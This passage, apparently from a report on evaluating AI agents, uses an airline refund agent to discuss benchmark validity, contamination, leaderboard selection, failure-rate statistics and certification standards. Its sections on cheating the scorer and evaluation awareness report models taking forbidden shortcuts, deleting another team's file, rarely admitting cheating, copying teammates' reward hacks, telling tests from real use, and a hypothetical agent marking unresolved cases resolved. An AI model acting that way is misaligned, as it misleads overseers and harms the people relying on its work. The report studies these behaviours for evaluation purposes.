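| Group booking | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| All requests | | 90% | 80.4% |

At a thousand requests a day, failures rise from 100 to 196, although the agent is no worse at anything.

An airline that knew the success rates and the new shares could calculate this drop without running another test. But a 50-case test with this mix contains only five group bookings, and three successes out of five give a 95% interval of 23% to 88%. When group bookings make up 30% of requests, that uncertainty alone produces a range of almost 20 percentage points in the overall success rate. The calculation also leaves out any kind of request that nobody thought to test.

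### Comparing scores with outcomes

Researchers rarely check benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to stand for, according to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026). *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a requirement called incremental validity, which means that a score must predict something that a general capability score doesn't.

One of the better comparisons concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into such projects, to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

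Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

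Both scores used the same tasks and code, so the gap comes from the judging alone. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise, so the gap doesn't show that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the gap may be smaller today.

In medicine, the gap between test results and use can come from the user. Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) reports that three language models did well on the scenarios alone. But people who used them chose the right next step no more often than a control group, and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. Users and models gave each other incomplete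 information, and users had trouble acting on the models' suggestions. The decisions were simulated, so the trial is closer to real use than an exam is, but it did not study patients. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, access to a model that did well alone also did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning.

A better answer key could narrow the gap METR found, but not the medical one. The refund agent's test has a similar weakness, because the model that plays the customer has a script containing all the relevant facts. A real customer may not know that the fare class matters, or may misread the agent's answer and cancel the wrong leg.

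### Leaked and familiar tests

Contamination means that test items have entered a model's training data, so the model can recall answers instead of working them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four public base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants). Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of this text was in the input.

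Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points.

The adjustment is harsh, since ERNIE could probably have solved many of the memorised items without having memorised them, and its adjusted HumanEval score of 3.7% is not a believable estimate of its programming ability. But the method also misses items that a model has memorised without reciting them word for word, so the true figure may not lie between the two averages.

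A controlled experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much contamination raises benchmark scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the clean copy averaged 42.5%.

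Developers can also tune a model to a known test without training on its questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the voting site Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at pleasing Arena's voters, but an airline's customers may differ from those voters.

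Changing a familiar test slightly can expose this sort of tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compares results on 89 coding tasks with results on versions modified to have different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The comparison includes no model known to be unfamiliar with the originals, so the drop may be partly because the modified tasks are harder.

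One task given to Kimi asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests checked the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi gave all four ranges, though the task had never mentioned them. This could have been a good guess, because textbooks teach standard ranges for each voice. But while solving 63 tasks normally, Kimi mentioned apparent hidden rules on nine, and its predecessor did so on one.

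### Reporting the best of many results

A developer can also get a high score by testing many versions and publishing the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies do this in private, and that Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. (Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.)

Suppose a vendor has 27 versions of the refund agent, all with a true success rate of 90%, and tests each on a different set of 50 cases. The best of the 27 will score about 97% on average, through luck alone. If every version faces the same 50 cases, luck inflates the best score less because the versions' scores tend to rise and fall together. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that outsiders know neither the number of hidden versions nor how closely their scores are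 related, so they can't apply a fixed correction.

Even a small advantage can change a ranking. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three of 394 gaps between neighbouring models were statistically significant, before accounting for hidden versions.

### Cheating the scorer

An agent can pass a test by exploiting how it is scored. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. Under normal instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% excluding passes obtained by cheating. Increasingly severe warnings not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the cheating involved looking up published solutions. NIST calls this solution contamination, in which an agent obtains information during a test that it would not have in the situation the test imitates.

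Cheating rates differ greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was using.

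A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tracker can't distinguish between models whose rates are close. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, extends from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating detection is imperfect too. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds. Asking the models about their cheating isn't a good substitute. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in the study took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they said this was wrong less than half the time.

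Cheating makes the agent's test score too high, and the agent could also cheat at work. For instance, it might mark unresolved cases as resolved because the airline measures it by the number it resolves.

### Models that can tell they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model that detects a test might behave better because it is being watched, or worse because a simulation has no real consequences. Either way, the score would poorly predict its behaviour with customers.

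The simplest way to measure whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each one came from a test. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. Among the closed models, the newest from each company scored highest.

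Some of this could come from differences in subject matter. Chat made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test would score about 0.60. The models scored well above that, though finer differences between the two sets may also have raised their scores.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. Testers can search a model's output for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of this awareness. The strength of the internal signal was also almost unrelated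 to whether a model mentioned being tested.

Neither study measured how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the relevant internal signals changed safety-related behaviour, so the effect is real in at least some models, but there is no general figure for its size. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

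More realistic tests should help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that nobody yet uses AI in some dangerous situations, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test no matter how realistic the details are. Refunds are easier to test realistically because the airline has real conversations to imitate. It could mix its test conversations with real ones and check whether the agent can tell them apart.

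### When a tested system is still the same system

The airline's agent will start to change as soon as testing ends. The developer may update the model, and the airline may add a tool for issuing hotel vouchers or rewrite its fare rules. The version tested may not even be the one on sale. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model listed on Chatbot Arena matched the one the public could use.

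An agent's behaviour can change while its score stays the same. Suppose the agent fails five of 50 cases, all two-card bookings, so the airline sends bookings of that kind to its staff. After an update, the agent handles two-card bookings correctly but fails five partial refunds instead. It still scores 90%, but staff are still handling the two-card bookings and nobody is checking the partial refunds. Comparing the two versions case by case, rather than by average score, would reveal this.

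An agent's behaviour can also change with its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Testing an agent alone would therefore be a poor way to predict how it behaves in a team.

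Customer behaviour also changes, partly because of the agent. If refunds become instant, more people will ask for them, and some will share the wording that gets them approved. Deploying the agent therefore shifts the operational profile away from the one it was tested on.

A practical rule would set out in advance which changes require which tests. A new model or a new tool that moves money would require the full test, a new fare rule would require only the cases it affects, and correcting a typo in the policy document would require nothing. Requiring the full test after every change would be safe but unworkable, while keeping old results for as long as the product's name stays the same would allow any change to go untested. The airline would also need a contract that stops the developer from replacing the model without notice. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend version-locked evaluation, which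 ties each result to a fixed version of the system.

Such a rule would still depend on someone's guess about what a change affects. A new fare rule, for example, lengthens the agent's instructions, which could change how it handles requests unrelated to fares. Rerunning a random sample of the other cases after each small change would check that guess with little extra testing.

### Private tests, fresh questions and real traffic

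Keeping test questions secret makes contamination and tuning harder. Gray Swan does this, as does *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark with a public leaderboard and a private test set. But outsiders can't repeat a secret test or look for mistakes in it. Other researchers found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because they could read the tasks. A secret test also needs protection from the developers being tested, who may be able to see the questions when the tester sends them to a model on the developers' servers.

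The history of SWE-bench shows how hard it is to replace a leaked test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the benchmark's original fixes or details of its tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

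OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If 30% were broken, a model that passed 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

Fresh questions help for a while, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee that a test is uncontaminated. A question published last week may be a copy of an old one. New questions may also be harder or easier than those they replace, so it's hard to tell whether a system has improved.

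Neither remedy gives the test the right mix of requests. To get that mix, the airline could run the agent on real requests while its staff continue to make the decisions, and compare the agent's decisions with theirs. This would also reveal kinds of request that the engineers had missed. But staff make mistakes and disagree, as METR's maintainers did, so the airline would need several people to judge a sample of cases. And because customers would be replying to the staff, the comparison wouldn't show how they respond to the agent. To learn that, the airline has to let the agent talk to some customers, at first with a person approving each payment.

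Once the agent works alone, the airline can have staff review a random sample of its cases. It shouldn't rely on complaints, because if the agent wrongly tells a customer that a refund is coming, the customer won't complain for days or weeks. If staff review 50 of the thousand requests each day, they will find about 35 failures a week at a 10% failure rate and about 70 at 20%, so a change like the one in the ski season would be obvious within a week.

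The same reviewers would take much longer to find rare failures. If one payment in ten thousand goes to the wrong person, they would find such an error about once every 200 days. The airline would do better to have ordinary software compare the card on every refund with the card on the booking.

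## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

The airline required that no more than one payment in ten thousand go to the wrong person. Staff reviewing a sample of live cases would need months to find even one such error. The airline would rather test the agent before launch and approve it after enough correct payments in a row. A short calculation gives the number needed.

### The limit after a clean test

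If the agent misdirects each payment with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of making n payments without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that misdirects one payment in a hundred would still make 50 correct payments in a row 61% of the time, so a clean test of 50 is hardly any evidence against that rate. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out only the rates that would produce the clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the 95% upper limit, which solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

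p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 payments | 7 hours at a thousand payments a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 payments | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 payments | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 payments | 10 months |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | about 340,000 years of continuous running |

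The last row is the target for catastrophic errors in American aviation, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The airline's own target is far easier to test. If a simulated conversation costs 50 cents, 30,000 of them cost $15,000.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent that misdirects one payment in 20,000 has half the error rate the airline allows, but only a 22% chance of making 30,000 payments without an error. The airline could decide in advance to allow one error, but it would then need about 47,000 payments. It must not restart the count after each error until it gets a clean series, because an agent that misdirects exactly one payment in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the clean test on one attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten.

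### What 130 clean runs show

Princeton's airline test has 26 tasks with five runs each, or 130 runs. If a model committed no severe violations in any of them and the runs were independent, the upper limit on its rate of severe violations would be 2.3%. At a thousand requests a day, a rate of 2.3% would mean about 23 severe violations a day.

The 130 runs aren't independent, because they cover only 26 different tasks. If an agent leaks personal data whenever someone asks about a group booking, and none of the tasks involves one, repeating them will never expose the fault. Counting each task once raises the limit to about 11%. The right figure lies between that and the limit for 130 independent runs, depending on how strongly results from the same task are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the 130 runs provide about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the limit is roughly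 7%. Statistical methods like NIST's can account for this correlation, but they can't correct for situations the tasks leave out.

Even 11% is too low if the tester misses violations. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to look for them. If such a model missed half of the severe violations, each of these limits would roughly double.

The same arithmetic applies to the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If those scenarios were a random sample, the same attacker could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones, and the calculation gives no limit for a better attacker. The Princeton group has suggested an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes unattended use. Showing that level of accuracy would take between 3,000 and 300,000 different cases without a failure.

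### Driving miles

The best-known application of the formula is to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles of driving it would take to show that these cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

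That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock then considered cars that do sometimes kill people but are really 20% safer than human drivers. The number of miles needed to show an improvement is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' true rate. The constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. The result is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, the test would need 215 billion miles. Small improvements take more miles to prove because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

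Young (2020), a driving safety consultant, disagrees with this pessimism in *Automated Driving System Safety*. Young calculates that a few million miles would be enough to validate a "Vision Zero" objective for fatal crashes in California, the United States or China, though Sweden would need 1.9 billion because its roads are already so safe. Young must be answering a different question, because by Kalra and Paddock's formula, five million miles without a death rule out only rates above 60 deaths per 100 million miles, about 55 times the human rate.

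Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since covered nearly the minimum distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. The company could show this difference because it is large and because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Waymo counts the two together, and 271.3 million miles would be slightly too few to show that its cars match the human death rate of 2013, even if nobody had died.

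Some independent evidence supports the claim that the cars crash less. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study from an institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Its researchers could calculate rates only for Waymo, because the other companies didn't publish their mileage. They also had to decide which events counted as failures. Of 736 reported crashes on public roads, they judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% to the police.

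Most of this evidence came from carrying paying passengers, so it supports Kalra and Paddock's view that companies can't collect enough miles before release. Pooling the miles assumes that software updates over the years didn't make the cars less safe.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made the general case against establishing extreme reliability by testing. Both worked at NASA, where software was taking over the control of aircraft. Their argument has four steps:

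1. A life-critical system may fail with a probability of at most about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours.
2. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are there from the start. But the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably, so failures look random and testers have to treat them statistically.
3. Testers who see only inputs and outputs must wait for failures. The average wait for the first one is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies on test.
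4. Every indirect method of shortening the wait depends on an assumption that would take just as long to check.

A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure.

One indirect way to estimate a very low failure rate is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the falling rate. In data that Butler and Finelli took from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% over six stages of repair. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take over 300,000 years.

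Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe after a clean test. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, and the system has run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s is

t / (t + s)

After one clean month, the airline should therefore give the agent only even odds of another. It would need nine clean months to be 90% confident about the tenth. An assessor who wants to be confident of a billion failure-free hours after testing for a few thousand must have been nearly that confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify that confidence, such as good development practice or the record of earlier products, and found none strong enough.

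These arguments concern extreme targets. At a thousand payments a day, the airline's target of one misdirected payment in ten thousand means one every ten days, which is in the range that Butler and Finelli label "low reliability". Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels can be justified scientifically, but the airline's target is modest enough to be among them. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. For the refund agent, the harder problem is finding 30,000 test cases that resemble the requests it will receive.

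### Starting from prior evidence

An airline may have good reasons to trust its agent before testing it, such as payment software that already restricts which cards the agent can use. Bayesian inference combines this prior confidence with the test results, but the answer depends on how plausible the assessor found each possible failure rate before the test, and few people can specify that. Researchers at City University London developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid the need for such a full description. The assessor makes one limited statement about their prior confidence, and the calculation assumes the least favourable set of beliefs compatible with it.

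Say the airline is confident to degree θ that the true rate is at most p₀, and wants to show that it is at most a higher rate, p₁. In the worst case, the rate is exactly p₀ if the airline is right and only just above p₁ if it is wrong. After n payments without an error, its confidence that the rate is at most p₁ is then at least

θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₁)ⁿ]

If the airline starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 100,000, about 8,300 clean payments make it 95% confident of meeting its limit of one in 10,000, just over a quarter of the 30,000 it would need without prior evidence. If it starts out only 50% confident, it needs about 32,700, so the prior evidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. If it has evidence only about the limit itself, so that p₀ equals p₁, the formula returns θ however long the test runs, because the true rate could be just above or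 just below the limit.

The reduction in testing therefore depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from something other than the test. An engineer's inspection of the payment software might justify that figure, but a general impression that the latest models are good would not. An applicant for a certificate also has an interest in overstating it.

### Faster and better-aimed tests

Testing faster helps if the system gets few inputs in use but can process test inputs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers could expect to reach the 10⁻⁹ level in 1.3 years if the system gets one input a day in use and processes each in a tenth of a second. If it gets ten inputs a second in use, the same test would take over a million years. They warn that systems that get inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and that someone has to check every answer.

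The refund agent suits this approach because the airline can run a thousand simulated conversations at once and have a program compare the cards. But the clean result then applies only to simulated customers. If the simulator draws on 200 scripts, 30,000 conversations contain far fewer than 30,000 independent cases, just as Princeton's 130 runs cover only 26 tasks.

Focusing tests on dangerous cases can reduce the number needed even more. If only one payment in a hundred involves a booking with two cards, and payments can be misdirected only on those bookings, the agent can fail on one in a hundred of them and still meet the overall limit of one in ten thousand. The airline would then need 299 clean tests of two-card bookings instead of 30,000 of all kinds.

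This works only if the other 99% of payments are safe. The payment software could guarantee that, for example by letting the agent refund only the card on file when there is just one. Without such a guarantee, the airline would have to test those payments too, and targeting would no longer reduce the amount of testing. Targeted testing therefore requires knowing where failures can happen, and it can miss unexpected failures elsewhere.

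### Adding a second system

Another approach is to build a rare-failure system from less reliable parts. If the agent misdirects one payment in a thousand, and a second model that checks its work misses one error in a thousand, only one payment in a million should be misdirected. The airline could test each part with about 3,000 cases, whereas testing the pair directly would take three million.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the checker is no more likely to fail on the cases that defeat the agent. Butler and Finelli show how much depends on this with three versions of a program that vote on every output. If each fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together with probability

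3p² ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

But people working on the same problem may make related mistakes, so the faults in their programs may not be independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Assuming independence is even less justified for language models, because they learn from much of the same text and, as Humanity's First Exam showed, tend to fail on the same questions. If the checking model missed 30% of the agent's errors, the pair would misdirect three payments in ten thousand, 300 times as many as the multiplication gives.

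A short test may not reveal the problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours and the versions fail together once in ten million. Testers could run the system for a century and probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred. Ordinary software that compares card numbers is a better check on the agent than a second language model, because it works in a completely different way. Even so, the agent and the software would both fail if the booking record contained the wrong card.

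### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

A pass-or-fail count doesn't show how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this for each test request as the probability that the model produces a specified harmful output, which can be far too small for the output to appear in a single run. They found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of requests. This let them use a small set of requests to forecast the emergence of harmful behaviour across sets up to a thousand times as large.

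As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. A test that runs each request once would almost certainly produce no harmful output. But if every tenfold increase in requests makes the riskiest one a hundred times riskier, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance, and a company with 100,000 users should expect the harmful output to occur.

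This approach assumes that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test, and that the pattern continues beyond the largest sample. It would fail if an unusual request triggered an entirely different fault, or if users actively looked for harmful outputs. Testers can check a forecast for a sample a thousand times larger by running that sample, if they can afford to. Butler and Finelli's objection still applies to forecasts beyond that range, because a model that predicts moderate failure rates accurately may be wrong about much lower ones, and no feasible experiment would reveal the error. Estimating the probability of one particular bad outcome is also much harder for an agent that acts in many steps than for a single reply.

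### Weighting failures by severity

The airline cares more about some errors than others, so it may prefer to limit the expected harm rather than the number of failures. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score this way:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

A low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 1% of runs therefore gets the same score, 0.9975, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 0.25% of runs. These weights treat one high-severity violation as equivalent to four low-severity ones. Few airlines would consider exposing a customer's passport details only four times as bad as a $20 overcharge.

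Giving severe failures more weight makes testing harder, because the worst failures tend to be the rarest. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars would need to drive 3.9 million failure-free miles to show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, and 70 times as many to show that they match the death rate. Testers can't reliably infer the rate of serious failures from the rate of minor ones, because the proportion that are serious can differ between systems. About 5.6% of human drivers' injury crashes involve a serious injury or death, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's. Assuming the human proportion would therefore overstate the danger of Waymo's cars, but it could understate the danger of another system. Counting failures at each level of severity avoids this assumption. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such results observed frequencies instead of probabilities, so that readers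 don't mistake them for risks in use.

If a type of failure never occurred in n trials, the upper limit on its expected harm per trial is about 3/n times the cost of one such failure. If the agent has made 3,000 payments without misdirecting any, and the largest possible refund is $40,000 for a group booking, the airline can rule out only an expected loss above $40 per payment. To lower that limit to 50 cents by testing alone, it would need 240,000 payments with none misdirected. If the payment software blocks unapproved refunds above $500, the original 3,000 payments are enough to reach the 50-cent limit.

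## What certification schemes accept as evidence

Regulators routinely approve airliners, chemical plants and cars even though the failures they fear most are too rare for any test to measure. They can do this because they also consider how engineers built the system, how analysis shows it could fail, and how similar systems have performed in service, none of which a benchmark score for the refund agent provides.

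### Aircraft

American and European aviation rules set the permitted probability of a failure according to how severe its effects could be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is.

DO-178C, the standard that regulators accept for airborne software, uses the same ranking of severity to decide how much work the developer must do.

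| Worst effect of the failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Usual software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

Engineers calculate failure probabilities mainly from the failure rates of hardware parts. DO-178C requires no such figure for software. DO-178B, its 1992 predecessor, found no method of estimating the probability of software errors that could be trusted at the levels needed.

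A developer must instead meet the objectives in the last column. For example, the developer must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, someone other than the person who did the work must verify 30 of the 71 objectives.

Here, unlike in a benchmark, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose conventional software pays a refund if the fare is refundable and the request came within a day, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Four well-chosen cases can show this for all three conditions. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

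Code coverage is useless as evidence for a language model. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a single conversation can exercise nearly all of it. The model's behavior depends on billions of learned values, and nobody can trace a requirement to any of them.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that assists or works alongside people, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", in which a developer defines the conditions the system will face, shows that the data cover them, documents the training, and tests the trained model on separate data. In a roadmap published the same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed starting with lower-risk uses and distinguished systems that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in service.

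A developer can also submit the service history of software that has already flown, if the developer can document its versions, operating conditions and errors. But a benchmark score alone could not get software approved at any of the four levels. Under EASA's proposal, a good test result would satisfy one part of learning assurance.

### Industrial protection systems

IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety functions, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A typical safety function closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

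| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the last is for those needed more often. The airline's agent makes a thousand payments a day, so the last column applies. The airline's limit of one misdirected payment in ten thousand comes to about 0.004 errors an hour, roughly 400 times the highest rate allowed at SIL 1. In the middle column, the same limit would correspond to SIL 3 or 4. A misdirected payment is much less serious than an explosion, so the airline can reasonably accept more of them.

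Software qualifies for a level mainly through the techniques its developers used, which become more demanding as the level rises. The standard also has an annex on statistical evidence for existing software, which uses the same arithmetic as the failure-free bound. This is the closest the mature fields come to accepting a test score. The annex requires that the test inputs have the same distribution as demands in use, that the runs be independent, and that the testers be able to detect every failure. The refund agent's fifty invented conversations don't meet the first condition.

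The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more permissive. It sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods can handle them on their own, with additional measures, or not at all. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to the Luxembourg data sheet *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

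Plant engineers can often avoid the problem by letting AI run the process and having a conventional system shut the process down if it reaches a fixed limit. They then need to certify only the conventional system. The airline's $500 block on unapproved refunds works the same way.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, rates each hazard from A to D by how severe the injury could be, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could keep control. At level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. As in aviation, software has to meet requirements on how it is developed instead of a target failure rate.

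ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise even when no part has failed, such as a car's camera system mistaking a pale lorry for the sky. Developers look for situations that trigger dangerous behaviour and reduce the risk from those they find. They then use simulation, track tests and road driving to argue that the situations they haven't found are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for machine learning, including on training data and monitoring after release.

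The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. To show this by driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take 100 cars 34 years of continuous running. The regulation therefore combines scenario tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from vehicles in service. A driving benchmark does not lead to approval in the EU. In the United States, the federal government doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which barely cover how well software drives.

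### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to many industries, and of the systems it permits, it regulates high-risk ones most strictly. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products (listed in the Act's Annex I) and AI used for sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants (Annex III). A program that ranks job applicants would need a conformity assessment, but the refund agent probably would not, because Annex III doesn't include airline refunds.

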